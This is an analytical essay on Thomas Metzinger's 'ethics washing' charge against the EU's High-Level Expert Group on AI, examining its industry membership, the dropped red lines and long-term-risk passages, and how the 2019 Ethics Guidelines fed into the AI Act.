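# Thomas Metzinger's "ethics washing" charge against the EU's expert group on AI

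## What did Metzinger accuse the expert group of, and who sat on it?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to advise it on AI. On 8 April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a non-binding document for organisations that build or use AI systems. One of the group's members, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately attacked the text in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the exercise "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate or voluntary principles to look responsible while postponing or avoiding binding rules.

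Within weeks of the op-ed, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler cited Metzinger's experience in *Nature* when he warned about industry's influence over AI law and ethics, according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). People who repeat the charge often treat three claims as one: that industry held too many seats, that it removed text it disliked, and that the Guidelines delayed legislation. The membership list largely settles the first, but the other two need different evidence.

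### One group, two documents

The group came out of the AI strategy that the Commission adopted in April 2018, which aimed to raise investment, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives a detailed account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which she wrote in her own name. She explains that governments, companies and international bodies were already producing AI principles, and firms in the single market were unsure which to follow. The Commission wanted one European text that was more practical than the existing lists, with guidance on, for example, what a company deploying an AI system should do to meet a principle of transparency.

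It asked the group for two documents. The first was the Guidelines, which were non-binding under the mandate. The second was a set of policy and investment recommendations to EU institutions and governments, which could propose new laws as well as spending. The register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also lists helping to prepare legislative proposals among the group's tasks. The same people therefore worked on both ethics and industrial policy from the start, which became important once critics asked who they were.

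The Commission gave the group nine months to write the Guidelines, with a first draft due by the end of 2018, six months after the first meeting, and a revised version three months later. The group met nine times in person. It published a draft for consultation on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. Smuha reports that members criticised the deadline, which left no time to test the practical checklist at the end of the document, so the Commission agreed to a pilot after publication. The recommendations followed in June 2019. The group's mandate ended in July 2020, according to the European Commission.

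The finished Guidelines require "trustworthy AI" to be lawful, ethical and robust. Four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) lead to seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The checklist turns each requirement into questions for developers and users.

### The op-ed

Metzinger was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz and sat on the group for the European University Association. He said in *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021) that he represented 800 universities and 37 national rectors' conferences. He had also signed the document he attacked. Smuha records that every member signed it and that nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

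Metzinger began *Ethics washing made in Europe* with praise. He wrote that Europe had taken the lead in the global debate and that the Guidelines, though "a compromise of which I am not proud", were still the best text in the world on AI ethics, with nothing comparable in the United States or China. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he called their legal grounding in European fundamental values excellent and the choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable". This was more than politeness, since he repeated the praise to university leaders in Paris that month. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports that he again called the Guidelines the best thing on the planet, but also described them as "strongly industry-dominated" in the same talk.

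Metzinger wrote that, below the level of abstract principles, the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Klöver and Fanta give the background in *No red lines*, an article for the German news site Netzpolitik that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch translated. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI to be ruled out altogether. The final text does not include that term, and a section on long-term risks had shrunk to a footnote. In this dispute, long-term risks meant conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements and general AI that improves itself.

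Metzinger attributed all this to a wider strategy. Industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", he wrote, to distract the public and to prevent or delay effective regulation. His examples in the Netzpolitik interview were the AI ethics institute Facebook was funding in Munich and the principles that companies from Google to SAP had written for themselves. He added that politicians sometimes staged ethics debates too, as a substitute for regulating. The examples show companies paying for talk about ethics and make the motive plausible, but neither shows that a law was delayed. Christoph Lütge, the head of the Munich institute, replied that it had no obligation towards Facebook and that outcomes mattered more than a donor's motives.

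Two years later Metzinger was harsher in an interview with *Forschung & Lehre*. He said that business representatives on the group had stopped more serious ethical approaches early on, and that large firms staged pseudo-debates while openly threatening to leave Europe if anyone regulated them. He granted that industry had one good argument, that strict standards in Europe could push research, investors and good scientists towards countries with low standards.

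In the op-ed, Metzinger also called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". His example was explainability, the demand that people be able to learn how an AI system reached a decision about them. He said the Guidelines used rhetoric to cover the difficulty of meeting it. Klöver and Fanta also found it unclear how anyone could meet this demand while research still lacked a workable method. But they found the document as a whole "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes, for instance where it calls for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before a system is even developed. The Guidelines were therefore vague in some places but not throughout, and the final text alone cannot show that the vagueness was deliberate.

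Metzinger wanted universities and civil society to "recapture the process" from industry. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he argued that only the new Commission, due to take office later in 2019, could realistically draw convincing red lines, because the United States had discredited itself and China was building mass surveillance. In Paris, he proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics.

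Other people close to the drafting were divided. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he was not a neutral reader, because he had helped Metzinger with passages that the group left out. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and a member of the group, wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* (2019) that he was proud to have contributed. A year later he and Metzinger signed *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background, which concluded that the few ethicists on the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". By then their target was the Commission, which had published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results and had passed over most of the group's proposals, including one for 720 university chairs in AI ethics.

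### Can AI be trustworthy?

In the op-ed, Metzinger called the Guidelines' central term, "trustworthy AI", "conceptual nonsense" because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". He also warned that a robust, reliable AI system would make an unscrupulous company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He wrote that the phrase served to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

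The group had heard the objection about wording before publication and had added a paragraph in reply. In that paragraph, as Smuha quotes it, the group wrote that striving for trustworthy AI concerns not only the system itself but also "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" around it, throughout its life. Trust in this sense applies to people, organisations and machines together. Andreas Duenser and David Douglas similarly argue that whether a system is trustworthy depends as much on the people who design, deploy and use it as on the system itself.

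This answers the claim that the phrase is nonsense. It also gives a formal answer to the practical worry, since a reliable system used by a dishonest firm would not meet the definition. But someone has to notice that the firm is dishonest, and the Guidelines leave the checking to developers and users. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the checklist provided for this as a tool for self-assessment. The same page introduces the seven requirements as things that "AI systems should meet", so its summary narrows the broad definition back to the machine. Metzinger himself had softened his position by the 2020 article, in which he and Coeckelbergh still saw fundamental conceptual problems in calling a technology trustworthy but praised the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness as "ethically laudable".

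### Counting the members

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including trade associations. They found ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 business members, but out of 56, with 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. Thierry Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the group had 50 experts at the end, 23 of them from industry.

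The Commission's July 2018 list, reproduced in *europa.eu AI* (2018), names the original 52 members and their affiliations. Sixteen held company posts, counting the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired several company boards. Four more worked for trade associations, bringing the business total to 20. The associations were DigitalEurope (the Brussels body that represented Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others), the engineering federation Orgalime, the Federation of German Industries and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Three other members are hard to place: Loubna Bouarfa, listed as a machine learning expert; Françoise Soulié Fogelman, a data-mining consultant; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Counting them as business would bring the total to 23.

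| Count | Total | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount of the July 2018 list | 52 | 20, or 23 with the three unclear cases | 18 | 7, including two independents | 4 |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 | not given | 10 | not given |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

Part of the disagreement comes from turnover. Breton explained that the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, and Airbus, which both news articles name, does not appear on the July 2018 list. EUobserver's total of 56 exceeds the group's size at both its appointment and its end, so it probably includes everyone who served at some point. The rest of the disagreement comes from how members were classified. Klöver and Fanta's figure of 26 is three above the highest that the July 2018 list supports. Turnover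 explains that gap only if some company people took over seats from other constituencies, and Breton said that the Commission had replaced like with like "whenever possible". The figure of four ethicists also depends on a strict definition. Four members held posts chiefly in philosophy or the ethics of technology (Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi, Metzinger and Aimee van Wynsberghe), while another four had ethics or philosophy in their job descriptions.

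Industry was the largest bloc on each of these counts, with between 38 and 50 per cent of the seats, but it never had a majority. Head counts may understate its presence. Ursula Pachl, who sat on the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own employee, by DigitalEurope and by the chair, who belonged to SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection had a seat. Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that his organisation got a seat only after a subsidiary union withdrew to make room.

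Breton defended the selection by citing the group's mandate, arguing that it had two documents to write, that even the first went well beyond ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Smuha adds that industry members were the people who would have to apply the Guidelines voluntarily. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope's director general and herself a member, praised a "very diverse" group in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) and elsewhere denied that it favoured industry. Breton's argument works better for investment advice than for a text on ethics, and the Commission chose to give both jobs to one panel. His argument is also hard to reconcile with EUobserver's finding, from internal documents, that the EU had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

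### Funding ties

EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members also had ties to Big Tech, through institutions with funding links to the companies. It gave the most detail on Floridi and Andrea Renda. Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. In 2019 he joined a Google advisory council that the company cancelled about a week after announcing it. Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020. He also worked at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

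Both men rejected the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Floridi said that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had played no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his activities, and that he had served on the group as an independent member. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared Big Tech's lobbying with the tobacco industry's, thought that company money could have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund. Even so, a funding tie is a poor guide to how a member behaved. The digital rights group Access Now also took money from technology companies, yet it pushed for regulation and red lines.

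Members appointed in a personal capacity had to declare their interests and have no conflicts of interest. Breton said the Commission had scrutinised the declarations. When EUobserver asked to see them, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot tell what members declared or how closely the Commission checked.

Smuha defends the group mainly by pointing to its decision rules rather than its seat numbers. The rules called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, so she argues that no one constituency could impose its views on the others. She adds that on the most disputed points, such as whether to mention general AI, members often did not divide along stakeholder lines. This is a fair answer to the charge that industry outvoted the rest, but a weaker one to Metzinger, who complained about deletions. Under a consensus rule, a determined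 minority has a good chance of keeping a sentence out by withholding its agreement, even though it cannot easily put one in.

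## What was removed from the Guidelines, and who wanted it out?

Metzinger's complaint about missing text covers two changes. The group dropped the term "red lines" before it published its first draft on 18 December 2018. It cut the passage on long-term risks between that draft and the final text of April 2019. Some members reportedly pushed for the first change, and different members reportedly threatened to leave over the second.

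### From red lines to critical concerns

An early version of the Guidelines leaked before the official draft appeared. It had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* by Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops. The section listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory", and the list was open to additions.

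This list probably grew out of work the group had assigned to Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of Zalando. Klöver and Fanta write that the two men organised several workshops and marked out forbidden areas, such as research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

The High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists all four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", together with a fifth item on longer-term concerns. But the group no longer wrote that these uses should not happen. In a note at the top of the section, it wrote that members "did not reach agreement" even on how far the listed areas raised concerns. It asked the public for comments and added that the list might become shorter.

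Within the items, the group usually paired a concern with an exception or a weaker duty. It wrote that identifying people without their consent, through techniques such as face recognition and automatic lie detection, raises strong legal and ethical concerns unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justifies it. The group said the default assumption should be that the person has not consented. It also wanted new, practical ways to give verified consent, because people online agree to almost anything without reading it. But it accepted that identification is sometimes desirable, for example to detect fraud or terrorist financing, and it did not rule out any form of surveillance.

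The item on covert AI came closest to a rule. The group wrote that a person "always has to know" whether the other party is a human being or a machine, and that developers and deployers are responsible for making sure of it. Two sentences later it gave them an easier way to comply, saying they could let people request and check this information. But someone who does not suspect that a caller is a machine has no reason to ask. The group also treated humanoid robots as possible covert systems and asked for careful ethical assessment of their development. It supported this passage with a 2016 paper on virtual reality that Metzinger had co-written.

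The group warned that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, could start an uncontrollable arms race, and it insisted that humans must remain accountable for all casualties. It then noted that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. The group backed a September 2018 European Parliament resolution that called for a common, legally binding position on these weapons, but it did not call for a ban in its own words.

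### The "never" on citizen scoring

Citizen scoring is the clearest example of the group's move from a prohibition to a set of conditions, because the December 2018 draft contained both. In the chapter on fundamental rights, the group wrote, without exceptions, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." Five pages later, it addressed scoring again under a much narrower heading, "Normative & Mass Citizen Scoring without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights".

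"Normative" scoring here means a general assessment of someone's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". The group wrote that such scoring endangers freedom and autonomy when public authorities do it on a large scale and in all areas of life. It considered this especially dangerous when the scoring conflicts with fundamental rights, or when it is disproportionate and has no clear, legitimate purpose that the authority has explained to the public.

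Suppose a city gave every resident a score for integrity, based on court records, unpaid bills and complaints from neighbours. The first passage would prohibit this outright. Under the second, the city could defend the scheme by publishing its purpose, arguing that the scheme was proportionate and asking residents to agree to it. That defence might well fail, but the argument would be about how the city ran the scheme.

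The group wrote the longer passage because public bodies already score people in ways that few would want to abolish. Its examples were school systems, e-learning and driving licences. For scoring in such limited areas, it asked for full transparency about process, purpose and method, and "ideally" a chance to opt out. By the end of the paragraph, it wrote that developers "should therefore ensure" the opt-out, so it had not settled how strict to be even in these areas.

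In the final Guidelines, the group replaced the "never" sentence with a statement that anyone who scores citizens needs a clear justification, and that the measures must be proportionate and fair. In some respects the new passage is stronger than the December one. It covers normative scoring by private actors as well as public authorities. In it, the group also warns that transparency alone does not make a score fair, and asks for a way to challenge and correct scores where people cannot opt out.

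A flat ban on "systematic scoring" would have covered school examinations, so the group had good grounds for rewriting the sentence. But the draft already defined the kind of scoring that worried everyone, the general moral grading of whole populations by the state. The group could have banned that practice without affecting examinations or driving licences. Instead, it allowed even moral grading if it was justified and proportionate, and Metzinger objected to that change.

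### What the final text still ruled out

The critical concerns also moved. In the December draft, they came at the end of the chapter on ethical purpose, where the group had set out its rights and principles. In the final Guidelines, as Smuha describes them, they appear in the last section, after the checklist, as examples that need careful consideration, alongside examples of the beneficial opportunities AI offers.

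Klöver and Fanta point out that the word "non-negotiable" disappeared along with "red lines". The group wrote instead about tensions between principles and about weighing and documenting trade-offs. Metzinger concluded that "now everything is up for negotiation", as quoted in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*.

Smuha, however, quotes a passage in which the group called certain fundamental rights and related principles "absolute", gave human dignity as an example, and said that nobody may balance them against other interests. In a second passage, the group wrote that where developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

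Metzinger knew about this qualification. In slides for a European Parliament panel on 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's final meeting before adoption, Metzinger (2019) wrote, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." On the next line he acknowledged that some situations can have no ethically acceptable trade-off. He had therefore raised his objection before the Guidelines were published, in nearly the same words he used afterwards.

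The final text therefore sets an absolute limit but names no use of AI that crosses it. A company planning a scoring system must decide for itself whether the system offends human dignity, and the Guidelines are voluntary in any case. A list of forbidden uses would have made that decision for the company. Metzinger was right that the group had removed limits on named uses, but he overstated the point when he said everything had become negotiable.

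Some of the language of balancing that Metzinger disliked also answered a request from outside the group. According to Smuha, people who commented on the draft had asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added the section on trade-offs in reply. The request was reasonable, because the December 2018 draft said only that there was "no set way" to deal with such conflicts and advised developers to document them and consult an ethical expert.

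### Who wanted the red lines out?

Metzinger himself is the main witness. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group's many industry representatives had pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document, and he wrote in the op-ed that they had vehemently insisted on it. The group decided by consensus, so such insistence would have carried weight. He also wrote that the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed.

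The Michael Dukakis Institute's article gives a milder version of the same events, in which allies of the technology industry "convinced the broader group" not to draw red lines. The two versions are compatible, since members can insist and persuade in the same negotiation. But the academics and civil society representatives would bear more responsibility if they were persuaded that a list of prohibitions was a bad idea than if they gave way to industry's insistence, perhaps to get the document finished.

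Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC supports Metzinger on the main point and is more specific. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry participants, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, tried to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Pachl is a valuable second witness because she and Metzinger belonged to different organisations, but she was also Bonefeld-Dahl's opponent. The two women shared responsibility for drafting the group's policy recommendations and were already arguing about whether Europe needed stricter laws.

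Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's article, she said that Europe had to "get it right" without stopping innovation or ignoring the risk of misuse. Someone might give this as a reason for preferring concerns to prohibitions, but it does not address Pachl's statement about what Bonefeld-Dahl did in the meetings.

In the public consultation on the December 2018 draft, Cornelia Kutterer, Microsoft's senior director for EU government affairs, wrote that the group had "taken the right approach" by presenting the uses as concerns and not as red lines. Her comment shows that Microsoft approved of the change. People sometimes cite it as proof that Microsoft removed the term, but the group had already made the change in the draft she was responding to. The comment also adds some support to Pachl's account, since Microsoft, one of DigitalEurope's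 largest members, wanted the result that Pachl says DigitalEurope's director worked for.

Smuha says that members of the same stakeholder group often disagreed with each other. Her examples are disputes over general AI and the "principle of beneficence", the idea that AI should do good. She does not include red lines among them, so we cannot tell from her account whether companies all took the same side on that issue. Bergmann is better evidence that they did not all think alike, because he worked for a company and had helped to draw up the list of prohibitions.

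The combined testimony makes it likely that industry members, and DigitalEurope in particular, pressed to have red lines removed. It does not show that they could have done so against everyone else's wishes. Metzinger and Pachl describe what the industry side wanted, but say much less about how the other members responded.

### The argument over long-term risks

The group did include the passage on long-term risks in the December 2018 draft, with a separate warning that the subject had been "highly controversial" among members. The group began the passage by conceding that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and that any concern about the distant future was speculative.

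The group then discussed how to treat unlikely disasters. It wrote that the probability of such scenarios might be very low, but that the harm could in some cases be very high. It compared these risks to "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability by scientific methods. Without a probability, one cannot use the simplest approach, which is to multiply probability by harm, so that a one-in-10,000 chance of harming a billion people counts as much as the certainty of harming 100,000. The group instead recommended keeping such risks in view and spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them.

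It gave three examples and explained each in a note:

- Artificial consciousness would mean AI systems with subjective experience. There is no widely accepted theory of consciousness, the group wrote, but if such systems were possible, their makers could create large amounts of suffering in them. Some systems might need rights. The group added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build artificial consciousness.
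- An artificial moral agent would reach its own moral judgements and act on them. The group's worry was that human beings might then no longer be responsible and accountable for what happened.
- A general AI that improves itself without supervision could produce a more powerful successor, which could do the same again. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each round of changes.

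The group kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns in the final Guidelines and recommended assessing them regularly. It dropped the three explanatory notes and moved the examples to a single footnote, where it noted that some people regard general AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence as long-term concerns while many others think them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta's statement that the section "disappeared completely" is therefore too strong, and so is Metzinger's claim, in the extracts reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks". But the group did remove nearly all of the reasoning behind these concerns, including why anyone would worry about artificial consciousness.

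Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he too considered these scenarios very unlikely, but he thought a low probability was no reason to leave a risk out. Smuha's account of the other side suggests that members widely accepted this principle. They disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were real enough to count as risks at all, and they argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption.

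Klöver and Fanta write that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns remained in the document. They do not identify their source for this or print a reply from either academic. Their named interviewees included Metzinger and Pachl, both unhappy with the outcome, so the report deserves some caution. It does fit Smuha's description of a dispute that cut across the stakeholder groups, although she names nobody.

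Nothing in the account of the threat suggests that Floridi was speaking for industry, although Klöver and Fanta mention that he had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, which could raise that suspicion. It is also not obvious what a technology company would have gained. Unlike a ban on facial recognition, which would cost its makers sales, a recommendation to study artificial consciousness would do technology companies little harm beyond some unwelcome publicity for AI as a dangerous technology.

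Some participants in the consultation did object to that kind of publicity. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, warned that the draft's negative tone could put European students off careers in AI, and said the Guidelines should not encourage "alarmists to delay progress". By contrast, Avin and Belfield wrote *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI* on behalf of a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk.

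The consultation did not settle the group's disagreement. It closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and Smuha reports that the responses split over general AI and artificial moral agents much as the members had. Some people found the draft too negative about AI in general, and others too optimistic. She gives no figures, so the balance of opinion is unknown, but the number of company seats on the group can hardly explain a split among outside commenters. Industry members may well have been glad to see the passage shrink, but the specific threat on record came from two academics, and many people outside the group shared their doubts.

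## Did the Guidelines delay binding law or prepare it?

A company gains little from weakening a voluntary document unless the document takes the place of a law or delays one. The ethics-washing charge is therefore mainly a claim that discussing ethics delays legislation.

### Ethics as an escape from regulation

The phrase "ethics washing" was about a year old when Metzinger used it. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited it to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal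 basis.

The Commission planned to base what became the Guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. People can go to court over a right, but they have no legal recourse if a company ignores an ethical principle. He suspected that the Commission would legislate only after companies had broken the principles often and in public, and he asked whether someone who wanted binding rights should therefore start by violating the voluntary principles.

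Wagner set six minimum conditions for a serious process:

- early and regular engagement with everyone who has a stake
- independent outside oversight
- openness about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no replacement of fundamental rights by ethics
- a clear account of how the commitments relate to the law, including what happens when the two conflict

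He thought the Commission's plan failed many of these, but he was writing before the expert group had published anything. The finished Guidelines do better, because the group tied its principles to the Charter, which gives them a justification. The group also consulted the public, although outsiders saw an official draft only after six of the nine months.

The consultation improved the Guidelines on the last two conditions. Smuha reports that many commenters thought the December 2018 draft confused ethics with law, and that at worst it seemed to suggest ethics washing. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, made "lawful" a separate component of trustworthy AI, and restated that the Guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. A company hoping for delay could sign such a disclaimer without giving anything up. On conflicts between law and ethics, the group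 wrote only that society "should endeavour to align them".

The Guidelines fail on oversight because no outside body checks whether the companies that adopt them follow them. They also partly fail on openness. The group published a summary of the comments and its responses, but outsiders still depend on rival members' accounts to learn why the red lines disappeared.

### Ethics bashing

Wagner wanted better ethics processes, but other critics concluded that ethics was useless. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, called this second reaction "ethics bashing". People who make this mistake equate moral philosophy with the ethics boards and self-regulation schemes that companies set up in its name, then dismiss it as public relations, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower theory. Bietti defends ethics as a method of inquiry that people can use to judge any policy,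 including self-regulation.

Metzinger wanted both more academic ethics and binding law, so he is not guilty of ethics bashing. In his 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he partly blamed his own profession, saying that academic philosophy had perhaps reacted too slowly. The philosopher Harcourt (2026) worries in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can also hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

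van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees with Bietti that ethics and its corporate use are different things, but asks why ethics was so easy to misuse. The answer offered is that most AI ethics consists of lists of principles, which companies can publish without enforcing. One of van Maanen's main examples is a framework co-written by Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group. Van Maanen would have ethicists start from a particular problem, find out how it arose and who has power over it, and learn from comparable cases. They would also accept some responsibility for how companies use their work.

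Van Maanen supports this with the example of a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed on what to do in particular cases and disagreed only when they discussed the principles behind their decisions. The expert group, by contrast, agreed on four principles but not on specific uses of AI such as citizen scoring. This counts against the idea that discussing concrete cases helps people agree. But it supports van Maanen's larger point about principles, since the group could agree on "fairness" without any member giving anything up.

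### The June 2019 recommendations

The group published its policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Guidelines. ALLAI, an organisation that group members Virginia Dignum and Catelijne Muller helped to found, summarised them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals first. The group also asked governments to monitor and restrict automated lethal weapons and to define "red lines", a term it had dropped the previous winter.

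The expert group was less firm on surveillance. It asked governments to refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance", and wrote that a pervasive AI surveillance system "would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", as quoted by VentureBeat (2019). A government could accept both statements and still argue that its own system was proportionate. The group became stricter on covert AI. Its December 2018 draft had suggested that letting people ask might be enough, but it now wanted AI systems to identify themselves to the people they deal with.

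The group also discussed new law in general. Smuha writes that it called for policymakers to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Inside Privacy (2019), a law-firm blog, reports a proposal to consider making trustworthiness assessments compulsory for such systems. Both accounts describe the proposals in cautious terms, as measures to "explore" or "consider". Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, points out that the group also warned against "prescriptive regulation" because too many rules could hold back innovation.

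Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvégi sat on the group, applauded the scoring ban and the call for red lines, but complained that the group's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Veale (2020) found significant deficits in the recommendations, including that they did not acknowledge who holds power over the digital economy's infrastructure.

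Even so, the recommendations count against the view that industry used the group to keep prohibitions off the agenda. The group had the same large business bloc when it asked for a ban in the document that was more likely to lead to legislation. Companies may have objected to red lines in guidelines they would be asked to follow, and cared less about a scoring ban aimed largely at governments. Or members may always have expected to deal with prohibitions in the second document. The public accounts do not show which explanation is right.

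### From White Paper to law

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 | The group publishes the Guidelines | Voluntary |
| 26 June 2019 | The group publishes its policy recommendations | Advice |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI | Consultation |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Draft law |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Law, applied in stages |
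| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | Binding |

Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The White Paper appeared within that period, but it set out options for a law instead of proposing one. It was also milder than a version that leaked in January. According to MIT Technology Review, the leaked draft suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, while the published version called only for a "broad European debate". Veale told the magazine that this was no surprise, because early Commission drafts are often deliberately bolder than the final text.

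Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh reviewed the White Paper in April 2020, in the Tagesspiegel Background article where they called the group's ethicists a fig leaf. They liked much of it and thought its strongest proposal was to require AI products to pass assessments before companies could sell them in Europe. They also praised its links to climate policy and its mention of "mental safety risks", which they connected to the way Facebook captures and sells people's attention.

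They mainly objected that the Commission planned to apply these assessments only to high-risk uses in selected sectors. They argued that software moves easily between sectors, so anything not clearly marked as high-risk could enter Europe unchecked and do damage later or somewhere unexpected. They also protested that the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons, and asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had.

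The two philosophers complained that the White Paper had come "too soon", before the group had finished its work. This weakens the claim that the ethics process was a way to delay binding law. The Commission could have used its experts' unfinished work as an excuse to wait, but it did not. The philosophers' complaint instead supports the charge that the Commission used its ethicists for show and then ignored them.

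By the time of the 2021 interview, the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and Metzinger objected mostly to its contents. The proposal excluded autonomous weapons in a single sentence. He attributed the exclusion to the arms lobby, though he also recalled that some members of the expert group had wanted to leave the subject to national governments. He still thought the basic European idea was exactly right.

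### What the Guidelines put into the law

The European Commission describes the group's work as central to its approach and lists the White Paper among the policies that drew on the group's recommendations. The Commission has an interest in saying so, but the legal texts support the claim. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, it wrote that the proposal's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were derived from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had helped pilot.

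Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, four of the group's seven requirements, became legal duties for high-risk systems in the proposal. The Commission addressed fairness mainly through checks for bias in data and left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. The product assessments that Metzinger and Coeckelbergh admired in the White Paper also resemble the advance oversight that the group had recommended in June 2019, which suggests that the Commission had ignored less of the group's work than they thought.

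In the final AI Act, the legislators cited the Guidelines in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They called the Guidelines' seven principles non-binding and recommended them as a basis for codes of conduct. A recital creates no duties, so it is weaker evidence of influence than the Act's requirements.

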